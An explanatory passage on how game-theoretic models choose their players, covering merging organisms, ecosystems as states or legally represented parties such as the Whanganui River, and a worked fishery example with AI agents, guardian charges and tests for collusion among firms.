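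Abramsky and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the mathematics for systems that add and remove selves in real time doesn't exist yet, but modellers have three partial fixes. To compare them, suppose the cut piece is a tenth of the slime mould and gets 10 units of food if it eats alone, while the large mass gets nothing. If the piece rejoins, the whole organism can reach more of the food and gets 15 units, or 1.5 for each tenth.

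| Repair | Who compares payoffs | Comparison | What the piece should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the smallest parts as players | The matter in the cut piece | 10 alone, 1.5 after rejoining | Eat alone |
| Follow lineages | All slime mould with the same genes | 10 in total, or 15 in total | Rejoin |
| Treat merging as a coalition | The piece and the large mass | 10 alone, or an agreed share of 15 | Rejoin if its share is above 10 |

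### Keeping the smallest parts

*Games of multicellularity* (Kaveh, Veller and Nowak, 2016) models cells that stay together after dividing until their group reaches a certain size, and then produce single cells again. The cells in a group play a game with each other, and each reproduces at a rate proportional to its payoff. Groups form and dissolve, but the players are always cells. This lets Kaveh and colleagues work out which strategy does better in any game with two strategies.

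The method can also explain why cooperation survives when groups merge. Suppose one group has 8 cooperators and 2 defectors, and another has 2 cooperators and 8 defectors. The first group does well, so its cooperators multiply by 4 and its defectors by 5. In the second group, the cooperators only replace themselves and the defectors double. The share of cooperators falls from 80 to 76 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 11 per cent in the second. But the merged group has 34 cooperators among 60 cells, so their overall share has risen from 50 to 57 per cent.

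*Promotion of cooperation in deme-structured populations with growth-merging dynamics* (Ribière, Abbara and Bitbol, 2026) studies populations that go through repeated cycles of growth, merging and dilution. It aims to reconcile experiments and models in which such cycles favour cooperation with other models in which dividing a population into groups has no such effect.

One weakness of this repair is that someone has to decide what the smallest parts are. A slime mould's cytoplasm flows and mixes, so the matter in the cut piece spreads out after the piece rejoins the rest. Cells are a natural choice for most other organisms, but the plant without pollen shows that even a cell can contain two players. The repair also can't represent a whole that has preferences of its own.

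### Following lineages

Evolutionary models can avoid the problem by counting descendants. They compare how fast populations with different traits grow, so no player has to survive to compare payoffs.

Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019), in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, use this method to compare 37 ways a group of up to seven cells can grow and break up. For example, a group of four might split into two pairs, or into a group of three and a single cell. There are two types of cell, and a newborn cell may switch type. Cells with higher payoffs divide more often, and groups with higher average payoffs grow faster. Across all the games they tested, only eight of the 37 life cycles gave the fastest growth in any game. In most of these eight, the group split either into single cells or into two nearly equal halves.

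One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A cooperator who meets a defector gets −3, and the defector gets c. A newborn cell is equally likely to be either type.

| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator (c) | Life cycle with the fastest growth |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Single cells that never form groups |
| Between 2 and 4 | Groups of four that split into two pairs |
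| Between 4 and 5 | Groups of seven that split into four and three |

A stronger temptation to defect leads to larger groups. Raising c makes defection more attractive to each cell, but it also raises a mixed pair's total payoff, which is c − 3, so mixed groups grow faster. A modeller who looked only at the cells' incentives would probably have predicted smaller groups.

Following lineages also changes the answer for the slime mould. The cut piece and the large mass have the same genes, as in Gardner and Grafen's clonal groups, so selection should favour whatever gives the two together the most descendants. If descendants depend on the total amount of food, the piece should rejoin. This is a prediction about what evolution would tend to produce if such cuts were common, not about what a particular slime mould will do. The method helps with firms or AI agents only if they are copied in proportion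 to how well they do.

### Treating a merger as a coalition

The third repair treats a merger as an agreement between players who both stay on the list. The piece and the large mass gain 5 units by rejoining. If they divided this gain equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution, the piece would get 12.5 units and the large mass 2.5. Both would get more than if the piece ate alone, and each player's payoffs can be compared in the usual way because both players still exist.

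But a slime mould can't keep such an agreement. Once the two have fused, nothing reserves 12.5 units for the matter that used to be the piece. If the food spreads evenly, the piece's share is 1.5 units, and a piece that cared only about its own matter would refuse to rejoin.

Coalition models therefore work best when the members have separate payoffs and can leave. Firms, fishing boats and AI agents with different principals often meet these conditions, though a modeller still has to choose a rule for dividing the gains, and the reaction of outsiders can make a merger unprofitable even if the rule is fair. Mitochondria do not meet them. They have lost most of their original genes, many of which moved to the nucleus, and they can no longer live outside the cell. Their ancestors may once have been members of something like a coalition, but mitochondria today have no option of leaving that a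 model could compare with staying.

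## Ecosystems: player, changing state or represented party

Most games don't need to model mitochondria as separate players, because they have become part of another player. An ecosystem, the living things in a place together with their physical surroundings, is harder to classify. A lake or a forest changes in response to what people do and affects how well they do, but it has no obvious choices or payoff.

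A modeller can put it into a game in three ways.

| Role of the ecosystem | What the model contains | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Changing state | A measure of the ecosystem's condition and a rule for how people's actions change it | The ecosystem reacts in the same way whatever its reaction leads to |
| Player | Options for the ecosystem and a payoff that explains which one it takes | The ecosystem would react differently if that served its payoff better |
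| Represented party | A guardian who makes choices, with a payoff based on the ecosystem's condition | Somebody has the authority to act for the ecosystem and uses it |

A guardian is a person or body authorised to act in the interest of something that can't act for itself. A model with a guardian usually needs a changing state too, because the guardian has to know what each choice will do to the ecosystem.

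### Games with a changing state

A state variable is a quantity that changes with the players' actions and affects their payoffs but makes no choices. Lloyd Shapley built such quantities into game theory in 1953 with stochastic games. In each state of a stochastic game, the players choose actions. The current state and these actions determine the players' payoffs and the probability of each possible next state.

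Suppose two herders share a meadow that is either green or bare. In a green year, a herder earns 2 by grazing lightly and 3 by grazing heavily, whatever the other does. If either grazes heavily, the meadow is bare the next year, and neither herder earns anything until it recovers.

If the game lasted only one green year, both herders would graze heavily. If it continues indefinitely, both grazing heavily is still an equilibrium, since one herder's restraint can't keep the meadow green. But if the herders care enough about later years, both grazing lightly is also an equilibrium, because a herder who switched to heavy grazing would get 3 and 0 in alternate years, an average of 1.5 instead of 2. The meadow therefore adds an equilibrium even though it isn't a player.

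### A cycle of recovery and depletion

*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) combines an evolutionary game with a changing environment. One of its examples is bacteria that release a useful substance, such as an enzyme, into their surroundings. Making the substance can benefit bacteria when it is scarce, but when it is plentiful, bacteria that use it without making any do better.

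The model follows two numbers between 0 and 1. The share of cooperators is x, and the condition of the environment is n, where 0 means depleted and 1 means full. The payoffs in the main example are as follows.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in a full environment | 3 | 0 |
| Defector in a full environment | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperator in a depleted environment | 5 | 1 |
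| Defector in a depleted environment | 3 | 0 |

When the environment is full, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, but when it is depleted, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. In between, each payoff is an average of its values in the full and depleted environments, weighted by n, the state of the environment.

The equation for the share of cooperators is

ε × dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff),

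where dx/dt is how fast x is changing. Cooperators spread when they do better than defectors. The number ε sets the relative speeds, and a small ε means that behaviour changes much faster than the environment. The equation for the environment is

dn/dt = n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x)).

Each cooperator improves the environment θ times as strongly as each defector degrades it. The factors x(1 − x) and n(1 − n) keep x and n between 0 and 1.

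With θ = 2, the last bracket is 3x − 1, so the environment improves when more than a third of the population cooperates. With the payoffs above, the cooperators' advantage is (1 + x)(1 − 2n), which is positive when the environment is less than half full. A population with few cooperators in a poor environment therefore goes through this cycle:

1. Cooperating pays better, so cooperators spread. The environment keeps getting worse until they make up a third of the population.
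2. The environment recovers while cooperators continue to spread.
3. Once the environment is more than half full, defecting pays better. Cooperators become rarer, but the environment goes on improving as long as they are above a third.
4. When they fall below a third, the environment declines. Once it is less than half full, cooperating pays again.

In this example the system repeats the same loop forever, unless it starts with a third of the population cooperating and the environment half full, in which case it stays there.

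Other payoffs can make the swings grow or die out. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. A 1 marks payoffs in a full environment and a 0 those in a depleted one. If defecting is always better in a full environment and cooperating is always better in a depleted one, the swings grow when

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

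The left side is the ratio of the gain from defecting against a defector to the gain from defecting against a cooperator. The right side is the same ratio for the gain from cooperating. In the example above, both sides are 1/2. If the left side is larger, the system keeps getting closer to the extremes and spends longer near each one before moving on. If the right side is larger, it settles into a steady mix.

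Weitz and colleagues give an example that swings, with these payoffs:

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full environment | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| Depleted environment | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The left side is 0.25/0.5 = 1/2 and the right side is 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. Suppose somebody rewards those who cooperate with defectors in a depleted environment, raising S₀ from 1 to 1.6. The right side becomes 0.85/1.5, or about 0.57, and the swings die out. If θ is still 2, the system settles with a third of the population cooperating and the environment about 76 per cent full. Any S₀ above 1.5 stops the swings. This fits the general advice Weitz and colleagues draw from the model, which is to reward cooperation when others defect in a depleted environment.

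If defecting still earns a higher payoff than cooperating against defectors when the environment is depleted, the environment collapses permanently. If cooperating in a depleted environment earns the higher payoff, but only against defectors, the result depends on the payoffs. The environment may partly recover, or it may stay depleted even though some of the population keeps cooperating.

In this model, whether the system oscillates or settles never depends on how fast behaviour changes relative to the environment. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) finds that relative speed does affect the outcome when the environment can grow or decay by itself or has tipping points. Many real resources are like this. A forest can regrow without anybody planting trees, whereas the environment in the earlier model recovers only through cooperators.

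Researchers have continued to make these models more realistic without giving the environment any choices. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) makes the payoffs depend directly on how many players cooperate, and finds stable cooperation in cases where a game with fixed payoffs would rule it out. *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025) adds empty sites, so the population can shrink as well as change its behaviour. If the environment can support enough life, clusters of cooperators can keep both the population and the environment in good condition. *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025) adds random fluctuations whose size depends on how much life the environment can support. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026),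 individuals can adapt to how others treated them before, including through reward and punishment.

### Games against nature

The phrase "game against nature" usually means a one-person decision whose result depends partly on chance, although it seems to suggest that nature is a player. For example, a farmer must choose between planting wheat and barley before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry.

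| | Wet year | Dry year | Average if 60% of years are wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Barley | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

Wheat gives the highest average, but a farmer who treats the weather as an opponent trying to do harm plants barley, which guarantees at least 4. That may be sensible if nobody knows the probabilities, but if they are known, it lowers the farmer's average by 1.4 a year. A real opponent would make the year dry whenever the farmer planted wheat, but the weather doesn't depend on what the farmer plants. Game theorists often label the chance moves in a game tree "Nature", but this Nature has fixed probabilities and no payoff.

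Ecosystems differ from the weather in this example because they do respond to what people do. This suggests an argument for listing them as players:

1. Anything that responds to people's actions and affects their payoffs is a player.
2. An ecosystem does both.
3. An ecosystem is therefore a player.

The second premise is true, but the first is false, because something can respond without choosing. When fertiliser runs off farms into a lake, algae multiply, the water turns green, and swimmers and anglers are worse off. The herders' meadow also responds, as does the price of wheat when farmers plant more of it.

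Kenton and colleagues proposed testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The lake fails this test. Suppose the local council starts dredging any lake that turns green. The lake will still turn green when fertiliser reaches it, because each alga multiplies when it has nutrients, regardless of what then happens to the lake.

Some of the lake's inhabitants can still be players. Algae and water plants compete for light, and in an evolutionary game the payoff for each is reproductive success. But green water helps the algae and kills the plants, so combining their payoffs doesn't give an obvious payoff for the lake.

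A much more plausible first premise is that something is a player if its responses depend on what those responses achieve. The second premise would then need evidence that whole ecosystems respond in this way.

### Breeding whole ecosystems

If ecosystems vary and pass on their traits, as players in evolutionary games do, selection could shape them as wholes. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that bred ecosystems much as farmers breed cattle.

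Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000), in *Artificial Ecosystem Selection*, tested this in flowerpots. They added forest soil, with its thousands of species, to pots of sterilised soil and planted a laboratory strain of mustard in each (Milius, *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*). When the plants had grown, they used soil from the pots with the biggest mustards to start a new set of sterilised pots. In a separate line, they did the same with the smallest mustards. They also bred miniature pond ecosystems for the acidity of their water.

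The ecosystems differed from one another, and their "offspring" inherited some of the differences. *Microbial Communities as Experimental Units* (Day, Beck and Foster, 2011) reports that three of the four experiments the group published that year showed a significant response to selection. However, the difference between the lines grew, shrank and then grew again. David Sloan Wilson thought this was normal for complex systems evolving apart, while Douglas Stoner, a biologist outside the team, asked how long such differences would last.

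One possible explanation is that the researchers had selected just one useful species. Day and colleagues doubt this for the soil experiment, where the lines came to differ in how much ammonium they contained. If nitrogen was scarce, a fast-growing species should have used up the ammonium instead of letting it accumulate. In a computer model by Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton, a single species was often enough to produce the selected trait, but in some runs several species had to interact.

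*Levels and limits in artificial selection of communities* (Blouin, Karimi and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment that shows how hard such results are to interpret. The researchers bred communities of microbes from a water treatment plant for low carbon dioxide emissions. Each of six lines had 30 communities. Every day for 21 days, the researchers pooled the three lowest-emitting communities in each line and used the mixture to start the next 30. In six control lines, they chose the three parent communities at random.

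Emissions fell by 60 per cent in the selected lines, but also by 38 per cent in the control lines. The difference was statistically significant, although only three of the six selected lines did significantly better than the controls. Blouin and colleagues also estimated the heritability of emissions at 52 per cent, which is very high. But the selected communities emitted less because they contained less living matter, not because they used carbon more efficiently.

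Across studies the evidence is weaker still. *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments that had random controls. On average, the selected communities did about 28 per cent better than the controls on the target trait, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7 per cent worse to 76 per cent better. Without one experiment, in which the selected communities did nine times as well as the controls, the average advantage falls to about 9 per cent. Thirteen experiments are too few to show that the method doesn't work, and it did better when researchers bred many communities in each line and didn't mix the parents.

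One reason for the weak results is that communities don't copy themselves very accurately. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* points out that cells reproduce several times between rounds of selection. Some species reproduce faster than others, so a community can lose the mix of species that made it worth choosing.

Even a perfect result would not have given the ecosystem a goal of its own. The researchers chose which containers would have offspring, and they bred one line of the same forest soil for big plants and another for small plants. The payoff was theirs, just as the payoff is the farmer's when cows are bred for milk. Outside the laboratory, forests don't usually produce young forests that inherit their mix of species, and more successful forests don't usually produce more of them. Natural selection therefore has little opportunity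 to give a forest as a whole a goal. Microbes that pass together from one host to the next come closer to breeding as a unit, but they are a special case.

### A river with guardians

An ecosystem can have a legal role in decisions without anyone claiming that it makes them. The best-known example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled historical claims over the river by the Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people, against the Crown. The Act recognises the river from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries and its "physical and metaphysical elements", as a living whole named Te Awa Tupua. It also makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person, with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one.

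Two people exercise those rights through an office called Te Pou Tupua, whose purpose is to be "the human face" of Te Awa Tupua. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown, and both sides jointly appoint the pair. The first were Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, as Scoop's *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (2017) reports. Keria Ponga later replaced Turia, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*.

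The guardians speak for the river, look after the land it owns, manage its fund and can take part in official proceedings that affect it. They must act in its interests and promote its health and well-being. If they act in good faith, they are not personally liable for what they do in office.

They don't control everything that happens to the river. The Act leaves existing private property rights alone and creates no new rights to water or fish, unless it expressly provides otherwise. Officials who make decisions under certain other laws must take the river's status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion.

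A small game shows what difference a guardian can make. Suppose a company can take a lot of water from a river or only a little. If it takes a lot, a guardian can object, which delays the project and partly reduces how much water the company takes. The guardian's payoff is the river's condition on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Company | Guardian | Company's payoff | River's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
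| Takes a little | Has nothing to object to | 7 | 8 |
| Takes a lot | Doesn't object | 10 | 2 |
| Takes a lot | Objects | 6 | 5 |

Without a guardian, the company takes a lot of water and the river's condition falls to 2. With one, the company can work out that the guardian will object, since 5 is better than 2. Taking a lot would then leave the company with 6, so it takes a little and gets 7. The river does nothing different in either case, but its condition goes from 2 to 8 because somebody with a choice now cares about it. (A guardian might also be able to charge people for what they take, such as fish.)

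This works only if the guardian ranks outcomes by the river's condition. If a guardian disliked conflict so much that objecting felt as bad as losing 4 points of river condition, objecting would be worth only 1, and the company would take a lot. This is a principal-agent problem with an unusual principal. A river can't complain about its guardian or choose another one, so people have to check on the guardian. The guardians of the Whanganui River must report to the iwi and hapū (subtribes) with interests in it, and New Zealand's Auditor-General audits their office.

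The river's interest may also be unclear. The Act defines health and well-being to include social, cultural, economic and environmental health, so two honest guardians could disagree about a project that brings jobs but warms the water. A modeller can treat the office as one composite player if the guardians usually settle such disagreements and act together, but two players would be a better model if each keeps trying to get a different result.

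The Act draws the boundary differently for different purposes. The river and its guardians' office have separate names and roles, but tax law treats them as the same person. The Act also includes among the values it recognises the saying "I am the River and the River is me", which expresses a bond between the river and its people that nobody can give away. A model that separates the river from its guardians is useful for predicting what a company will do, but the people of the river don't describe their relationship to the river that way.

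### Interests without a place on the list

Some people may still object to leaving ecosystems off the list of players. If only players have payoffs, and we judge outcomes by those payoffs, then nothing that happens to a river counts unless it affects a player.

But the list of players doesn't have to determine whose interests count. Anyone judging an outcome can count the welfare of a newborn, who makes no decisions, and can also count the condition of a river, or the welfare of the animals in it if one thinks that only they have interests. In the water example, the company's payoff plus the river's condition is 15 if the company takes a little and 12 if it takes a lot without an objection, so taking a little is better by that standard.

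Anyone using this standard has to decide how much a point of river condition is worth. Taking a little lowers the company's payoff by 3 and improves the river by 6, so it is the better outcome only if a point for the river counts for more than half a point for the company. Making the river a player wouldn't settle this, because payoffs don't determine how to weigh one player against another.

The objection is right that a welfare standard alone doesn't protect anything. A company that cares only about its own payoff will still take a lot of water, however badly an observer rates the result. That changes only if the river's condition is part of the payoff of someone who can act, such as a guardian, a regulator or a company whose customers care about rivers.

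## One fishery with its boundaries drawn in different ways

A guardian can protect a fish stock as well as a river, for example by charging boats to fish. The charge it needs to set depends on how many players the boats count as. In this version of the earlier example, the four fishing boats with AI agents share a lake, and each boat has a different owner. Each agent chooses its boat's fishing effort, such as the number of days it goes out. In what follows, only the grouping of these four decisions changes.

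### From fish to incomes

Economists call the standard model of such a fishery the Gordon-Schaefer model. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, use it to study countries that share a fish stock. If s is the stock, X the boats' total effort and t the time in years, the stock changes at the rate

ds/dt = 0.8s(1 − s/16) − 0.05Xs.

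The first term is natural growth. A small stock grows by almost 80 per cent a year, but growth slows as the fish compete for food, and it stops when the stock reaches 16. The second term is the catch. Each unit of effort takes 5 per cent of the stock a year. The stock settles when the two terms are equal. Dividing both by s gives 0.8(1 − s/16) = 0.05X, so s = 16 − X.

Fish sell for 20 a unit, so a unit of effort brings in 20 × 0.05 × s = s, which is 16 − X once the stock has settled. Effort costs 4 a unit, leaving a profit of 12 − X per unit of effort.

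A player who exerts effort x while the others exert R in total earns x(12 − R − x), which is highest at x = (12 − R)/2. If all n players choose their effort this way, R is (n − 1)x, so each exerts 12/(n + 1).

### Four groupings

In the first row of the table, each agent maximises its owner's income, so the two can count as one player.

| Grouping | Total effort | Stock | Yearly catch | Income per boat |
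|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate players | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.07 | 5.76 |
| One pair merged, two boats separate | 9 | 7 | 3.15 | 4.5 in the pair, 9 for each outsider |
| Two vendors, each maximising its two clients' joint income | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| One player | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 |

The single player catches the least fish but earns the most. Four separate players together exert 60 per cent more effort than the single player and catch about 2 per cent more fish.

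The second row shows the merger paradox again, since merging cuts the pair's joint income from 11.52 to 9. If the other two boats then merge, their income falls from 9 each to 8, while the first pair's rises from 4.5 each to 8. Each pair earns the most when it stays separate and the other pair merges.

The single-player arrangement in the last row is also hard to sustain by agreement. If one of the four owners leaves, the game has two players, the leaver and the remaining group of three, and each player earns 16. The leaver gets 16 instead of 9, and the other three owners get 5.33 each. Pintassilgo and colleagues treat a coalition of countries as a "meta player" once it has formed, but they also ask whether its members would stay. If the countries are identical, a coalition is stable only when there are two countries and both join. Differences in costs help, but in the researchers' 50,000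 simulations an agreement among all the countries was never stable once there were seven. A one-player model therefore needs something that keeps the owners together, such as a company that owns all four boats.

The vendors' row also rests on an assumption, because vendors earn fees rather than fish. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models a vendor that sells pricing software to rival firms for a flat fee. The vendor made prices respond more strongly to demand but didn't raise them on average, because higher average prices would have tempted firms to turn down the software and undercut those that used it. Two fishing vendors on flat fees might likewise do little to limit fishing effort, and the stock could end up closer to 6.4 than to 8.

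### Four copies that fish like one owner

Now suppose the four agents are copies of one AI model. Each cares only about its own boat's income but assumes the others will choose as it does, as in the evidential argument about the prisoner's dilemma. Each therefore compares only outcomes in which every boat puts in the same effort, x. Its income is then x(12 − 4x), which is highest at x = 1.5. Total effort is 6, the stock is 10 and each boat earns 9, the same as with one player.

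The numbers are equal, but the structure is different, because there are still four payoffs here and nobody has compared different ways of dividing the work. Other structures also lead to 6. In Roemer (2018), *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, players who trust each other choose the effort they would like everybody to choose, without believing that their choice determines anyone else's. Roemer calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium, and proves that in games like fishing on a common lake no other outcome is better for some players and worse for none. Four separate, selfish players would also stop at 6 if somebody charged them 4.5 for each unit of effort.

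AI agents sometimes reach a sustainable total in this uncoordinated way. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example from the GovSim fishery, where five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons. Each agent worked out separately that it should take 10 tons. That left 50 tons, just enough to refill the lake, although no agent had proposed a total.

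It is less clear that agents would treat their similarity as a reason to hold back. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes two pieces of reasoning by AI models in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, each against an opponent described as 60 per cent similar. In one, the model cooperates because its choice makes the other player more likely to choose the same. In the other, the model defects because a similar player would also see that defecting is the dominant strategy.

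The copies and the single owner get different results when the best plan needs boats to do different things. If there were a second, identical lake and each boat could fish in only one, the owner of all four boats would send two to each lake and earn 18 a boat. Copies that respond identically would all go to the same lake and still earn 9 a boat, much as the agents in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues often crowded onto one server.

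### The guardian's charge

Now add a guardian who moves first and wants a stock of 12, which means a total effort of 4. The guardian sets a charge of k per unit of effort, so each unit earns 12 − k − X, and n players together exert n(12 − k)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to 4 gives

k = 8 − 4/n = 4 + 4(1 − 1/n).

The charge must be 7 for four players, 6 for two and 4 for one.

The first 4 is in the formula because the guardian wants more fish in the lake than even a sole owner would leave. The rest covers harm to others. When total effort is 4, adding one unit lowers the earnings of each existing unit by 1. A player who exerts 1/n of the effort already bears 1/n of that loss and ignores the remainder. Brueckner (2002), in *Internalization of Airport Congestion*, derives the same rule for flight delays. An airline should pay the cost of the delay that an extra flight causes, multiplied by one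 minus the airline's share of the airport's flights. With four equal airlines, each should pay three-quarters of that cost, and an airline that has the airport to itself should pay nothing.

A guardian who miscounts the players gets the wrong stock.

| Charge | Stock with four players | Stock with two players | Stock with one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (right for one player) | 9.6 | 10.67 | 12 |
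| 6 (right for two) | 11.2 | 12 | 13 |
| 7 (right for four) | 12 | 12.67 | 13.5 |

Counting too few players leaves the lake short of fish, while counting too many leaves more fish than the guardian wanted and reduces the owners' income.

The grouping also affects who would support the charge. With four separate players and a charge of 7, each boat exerts 1 unit of effort and keeps 1, compared with 5.76 before. If the guardian refunds the money in equal fixed shares, each boat gets another 7, for a total of 8. The same scheme with a charge of 6 leaves the two vendors' clients at 8, where they were before. A single owner would get 8 a boat instead of 9. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) shows that a charge can sometimes raise every user's income even without a refund. This requires total revenue to fall at a slowing rate as effort rises. On this lake, revenue is X(16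 − X), which falls faster and faster past its peak, so the owners gain only if they get a refund.

If there is no refund, the owners have a reason to look like one player. Four separate players who convince the guardian that they are a single company pay 4 instead of 7, and each keeps 2.56 instead of 1. This is the reverse of what the bidders with false names did when they posed as more people than they were. A related problem arises if the guardian keeps recalculating the charge from what the boats do. In *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, Brueckner and Verhoef (2009) point out that large users who understand the rule behind a toll will take into account their own effect on it. The usual toll then no longer leads to the best outcome, and Brueckner and Verhoef work out other rules that do.

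Knowing who owns what may not be enough to draw the boundaries either. An article in Access Magazine explains that charging all airlines the same toll would distort traffic at an airport dominated by one or two airlines, but only if large airlines take into account the delays they cause to their own flights. The economist Joseph Daniel has argued that they don't. If he is right, a large airline should pay as much per flight as a small one, even though one company owns all its flights.

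### Telling the groupings apart

The guardian therefore needs evidence about how the boats behave. It can't infer the number of players from total effort without knowing the boats' costs. For example, a total of 8 is consistent with two players with costs of 4 per unit and with four players with costs of 6.

The guardian learns more from changes in total effort. If the charge rises by 1, total effort falls by n/(n + 1) with n players, whatever their costs are. That is 0.8 for four players, 0.67 for two and 0.5 for one. But it also falls by 0.5 for the four copies, so the guardian can't distinguish them from a single owner by charging everybody.

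A change that affects only one boat can. Suppose boat A's engine wears out and its effort costs 5 a unit instead of 4. The table shows how each boat's effort changes, assuming that a player with several equally cheap boats divides the work evenly among them, that the copy on boat A still treats its choice as settling all four, and that the other copies don't learn of A's costs.

| Grouping | Boat A | Boat B | Boats C and D, each | Total |
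|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate players | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| A and B merged | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vendors, one serving A and B | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| One player | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Four copies | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

When each boat is a separate player, A cuts back, the stock recovers a little, and the other boats fish slightly more. When one player controls A and other boats, it moves A's work to a cheaper boat, because in this model only a player's cheapest boats fish. Real boats can't take on unlimited work, so the shift would be smaller, but boats under the same player as A should still respond more than boats under other players.

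Economists use the same idea to find out whether firms act together. *Learning Firm Conduct* (Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2024) traces one version to a 1981 study of how prices respond to a tax on each unit sold. That method works only for a narrow class of models. A more general one uses changes in rivals' costs, products or taxes, and each kind of change reveals something different about how firms behave. The most useful evidence for choosing a tax rate is how firms reacted to earlier changes in that tax, which suggests that a guardian should keep records of its own past charges. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) compares two ways of predicting a firm's prices, one based on the firm's own products and one that adds the products of its suspected partners. Under certain conditions, the second predicts better if the firms are colluding.

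The two-vendor grouping has a close counterpart in the American rental market. Two programs dominated rent-setting software there until December 2017, when RealPage, which owned one, bought the other. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested which grouping of landlords best explained rents between 2005 and 2019. Before the purchase, a model in which landlords with the same software maximise their joint profit explained rents best, and there was no significant sign of coordination between the two programs' clients. They estimate that coordination among landlords with the same software added $25 a month to the average rent of their apartments. They don't explain how the coordination came about or judge whether it was legal. The software also led its users to cut rents more than other landlords did in the recession of 2008 to 2010, and to fill more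 apartments.

Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, proposes a simpler sign of an agreement among a pricing vendor's clients. If they have one, their prices should rise as more of their competitors sign up, and if they don't, average prices should stay the same. On the lake, the corresponding sign is a fall in total effort. With a single vendor that maximises its clients' joint income, total effort is 9.6 with one client, 9 with two, 8 with three and 6 with four.

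Boats whose decisions move together don't necessarily count as one player. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) find that sharing information makes sellers' prices more correlated and more sensitive to changes in demand for a rival's product. A common vendor strengthens both effects, but they also appear when each seller uses its own independently designed algorithm.

### Before the stock settles

All these figures describe the lake after the stock has stopped changing. Kotchen and Salant acknowledge that this kind of analysis ignores the time the stock takes to settle, which can matter a great deal. Suppose four separate players have fished the stock down to 6.4, and the guardian introduces the charge of 7 overnight. A unit of effort now brings in 6.4 and costs 11, so every boat stops fishing. Fishing becomes profitable again only when the stock passes 11, which takes about a year and a half.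 Some owners may have sold their boats by then, and a charge set for four players would be wrong for those who remain.

The delay can also make the tests misleading. When boat A's costs rise, the other separate players fish more only as the stock recovers. A guardian who checked after only a week might see no response and mistake them for the copies.

We also can't tell from a settled stock how much the players care about the future. The model gives income in distant years the same weight as income now. A sole owner who cared only about today would keep fishing as long as the stock was above 4, the level at which a unit of effort just covers its cost. Four patient owners might all hold back because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't, so a stock of 10 could come from four separate players without any charge.

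The players may not find the equilibrium. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the AI models in the original GovSim study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Those models date from 2024, but newer ones can depart from the formula in the opposite direction. In the fishery formula, total effort rises with the number of players, but in the shared-budget test by Paliskara and colleagues, fewer of Sonnet 5's agents did anything in teams of sixteen than in teams of four.

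People use rules of thumb too. Dearing and colleagues found that a rule of charging twice the cost fitted the prices of marijuana shops in Washington State from 2014 to 2017 better than a Nash equilibrium did. Suppose the boats followed a similar rule and went out whenever a unit of effort would bring in at least twice its cost. They would fish the stock down to 8, the same as the two vendors, no matter who owned the boats. But if the guardian then added a charge of 1 and the boats counted it as a cost, total effort would fall by 2, more than it would in equilibrium with any number of players.
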